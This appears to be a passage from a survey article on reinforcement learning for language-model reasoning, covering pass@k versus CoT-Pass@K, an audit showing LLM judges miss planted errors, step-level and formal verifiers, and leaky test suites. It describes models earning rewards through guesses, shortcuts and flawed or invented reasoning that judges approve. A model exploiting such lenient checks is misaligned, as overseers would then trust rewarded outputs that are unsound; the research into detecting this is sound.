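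After reinforcement learning on 40 reasoning tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first measure had fallen on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On the tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. If the answer does not depend on the rationale, every rationale passes the filter at the same rate, so the filter cannot favor one over another. A little fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without lowering accuracy.

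### The dispute over CoT-Pass@K

Spurious successes complicate the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing solutions more common. Much of that evidence uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right answer, even by a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly, which real models do not, would solve about 64% of them at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same objection to large k. It proposes counting only the problems on which at least a chosen fraction of attempts succeed, which penalises guessing.

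Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a language-model judge approves the reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the rationale. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k when both had many attempts, but the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and a benchmark with many physics problems showed no improvement.

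They also repeated the training and tracked the judge's verdicts. The share of correct answers that the judge approved rose from the first steps and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning.

Wen and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Suppose valid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and invalid reasoning with a lower probability β. (This β is unrelated to the exponent above.) With large groups of attempts, the average GRPO advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt, is

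(1 − v)(α − β) / σ for valid reasoning, and −v(α − β) / σ for invalid reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Valid reasoning therefore becomes more common as long as α exceeds β.

The theorem treats all invalid reasoning as one group, but the mix of strategies within that group can change. In the three-strategy calculation, α is 0.9 and β starts at 0.33. After three rounds, the guesses are mostly gone but the shortcut remains, and β has risen to 0.92. Because β now exceeds α, the theorem's condition no longer holds, and valid reasoning begins to decline. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the advantage of valid reasoning. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when biases from pre-training lead to right answers, and that training may then reinforce those biases.

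The more serious challenge concerns the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made controlled edits to 720 solutions with correct answers. One edit changed a single number midway through the reasoning, another changed only the final answer, and a third replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. They gave every version to three judges, including the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had used. The table shows how often each judge approved.

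| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted measurably to the changed number. The two larger ones rejected most wrong answers but became more lenient when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They apparently checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer more than whether the steps were valid. The original judge approved most wrong answers. The test does not prove that the judges would miss a badly broken argument, because one changed number may be harmless in a long solution, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each change affected later steps.

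The metric also made much less difference for newer models. Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points on average for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The same judge approved 61.6% of the older models' correct solutions and 94.8% of the newer models' correct solutions. The newer models may reason better, or they may write solutions that look more consistent to a judge that overlooks errors.

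This weakens but does not refute the case that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning itself. The judges rejected many of the older models' solutions, and Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. But the size of the gap they report depends on a judge that missed the errors planted in the audit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists evidence for both sides of the wider debate and names contaminated data and benchmark design among the confounding factors.

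### Checking steps and proofs

A judge that checks each step of a rationale can act as a second filter during training. If it approves a fraction a of the valid rationales that reach the correct answer and a fraction b of the invalid ones that do, the odds that an accepted rationale is valid are multiplied by a/b. In the four-choice example, a judge with a = 90% and b = 30% would raise the valid share from 31% to 57%. A judge that approves both kinds equally often would leave the share at 31% and only reduce the amount of data. Any flawed style of reasoning that the judge reliably misses could also spread, like other exploits of a filter.

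Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution, penalizing it less the closer its guess was to the right step. They then used it to set rewards in reinforcement learning: 1 for a correct answer with no detected flaw, 0 for a correct answer with a detected flaw, and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so it reinforces flawed successes early in training, when most attempts fail, and discourages them later, once most succeed. This reduced the detected flaws and improved accuracy on competition mathematics and science questions. In a preliminary run, giving flawed successes the same negative reward as failures also improved final accuracy, but progress was slower at first.

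Formal logic allows stricter checks. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that inferred a system was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but never cited the rule connecting these facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently by filling in the missing rule. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a worse failure in university mathematics, where attempted proofs of a false statement relied on invented algebraic facts. Human graders gave these proofs zero, while nearly every leading model used as a judge gave them 0.9 out of 1.

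Formal checks leave gaps when a model also reasons in ordinary language. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model explores whether a conclusion follows and submits a formal proof to a software checker. Its rewards depend on the proof, the correct label and the agreement between them. An accepted proof supports the claim that the conclusion follows, but the system does not check every sentence of the written reasoning. Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, so the reward for a negative verdict still depends on the answer key.

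Programs can run on new inputs, so extra tests are the closest modern equivalent of the altered tables. Those tests can be wrong too. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a stricter test suite, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) verified only about 48% as wrong.

When a theorem prover writes the whole argument in a formal language, the filter checks the reasoning itself. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, so e is zero and every accepted proof is valid, no matter how rare successes are. Giving extra weight to hard theorems therefore doesn't bring in worse reasoning. But a valid proof can still answer the wrong question, because the checker only verifies the proof of the formal statement, which may mistranslate the original problem.
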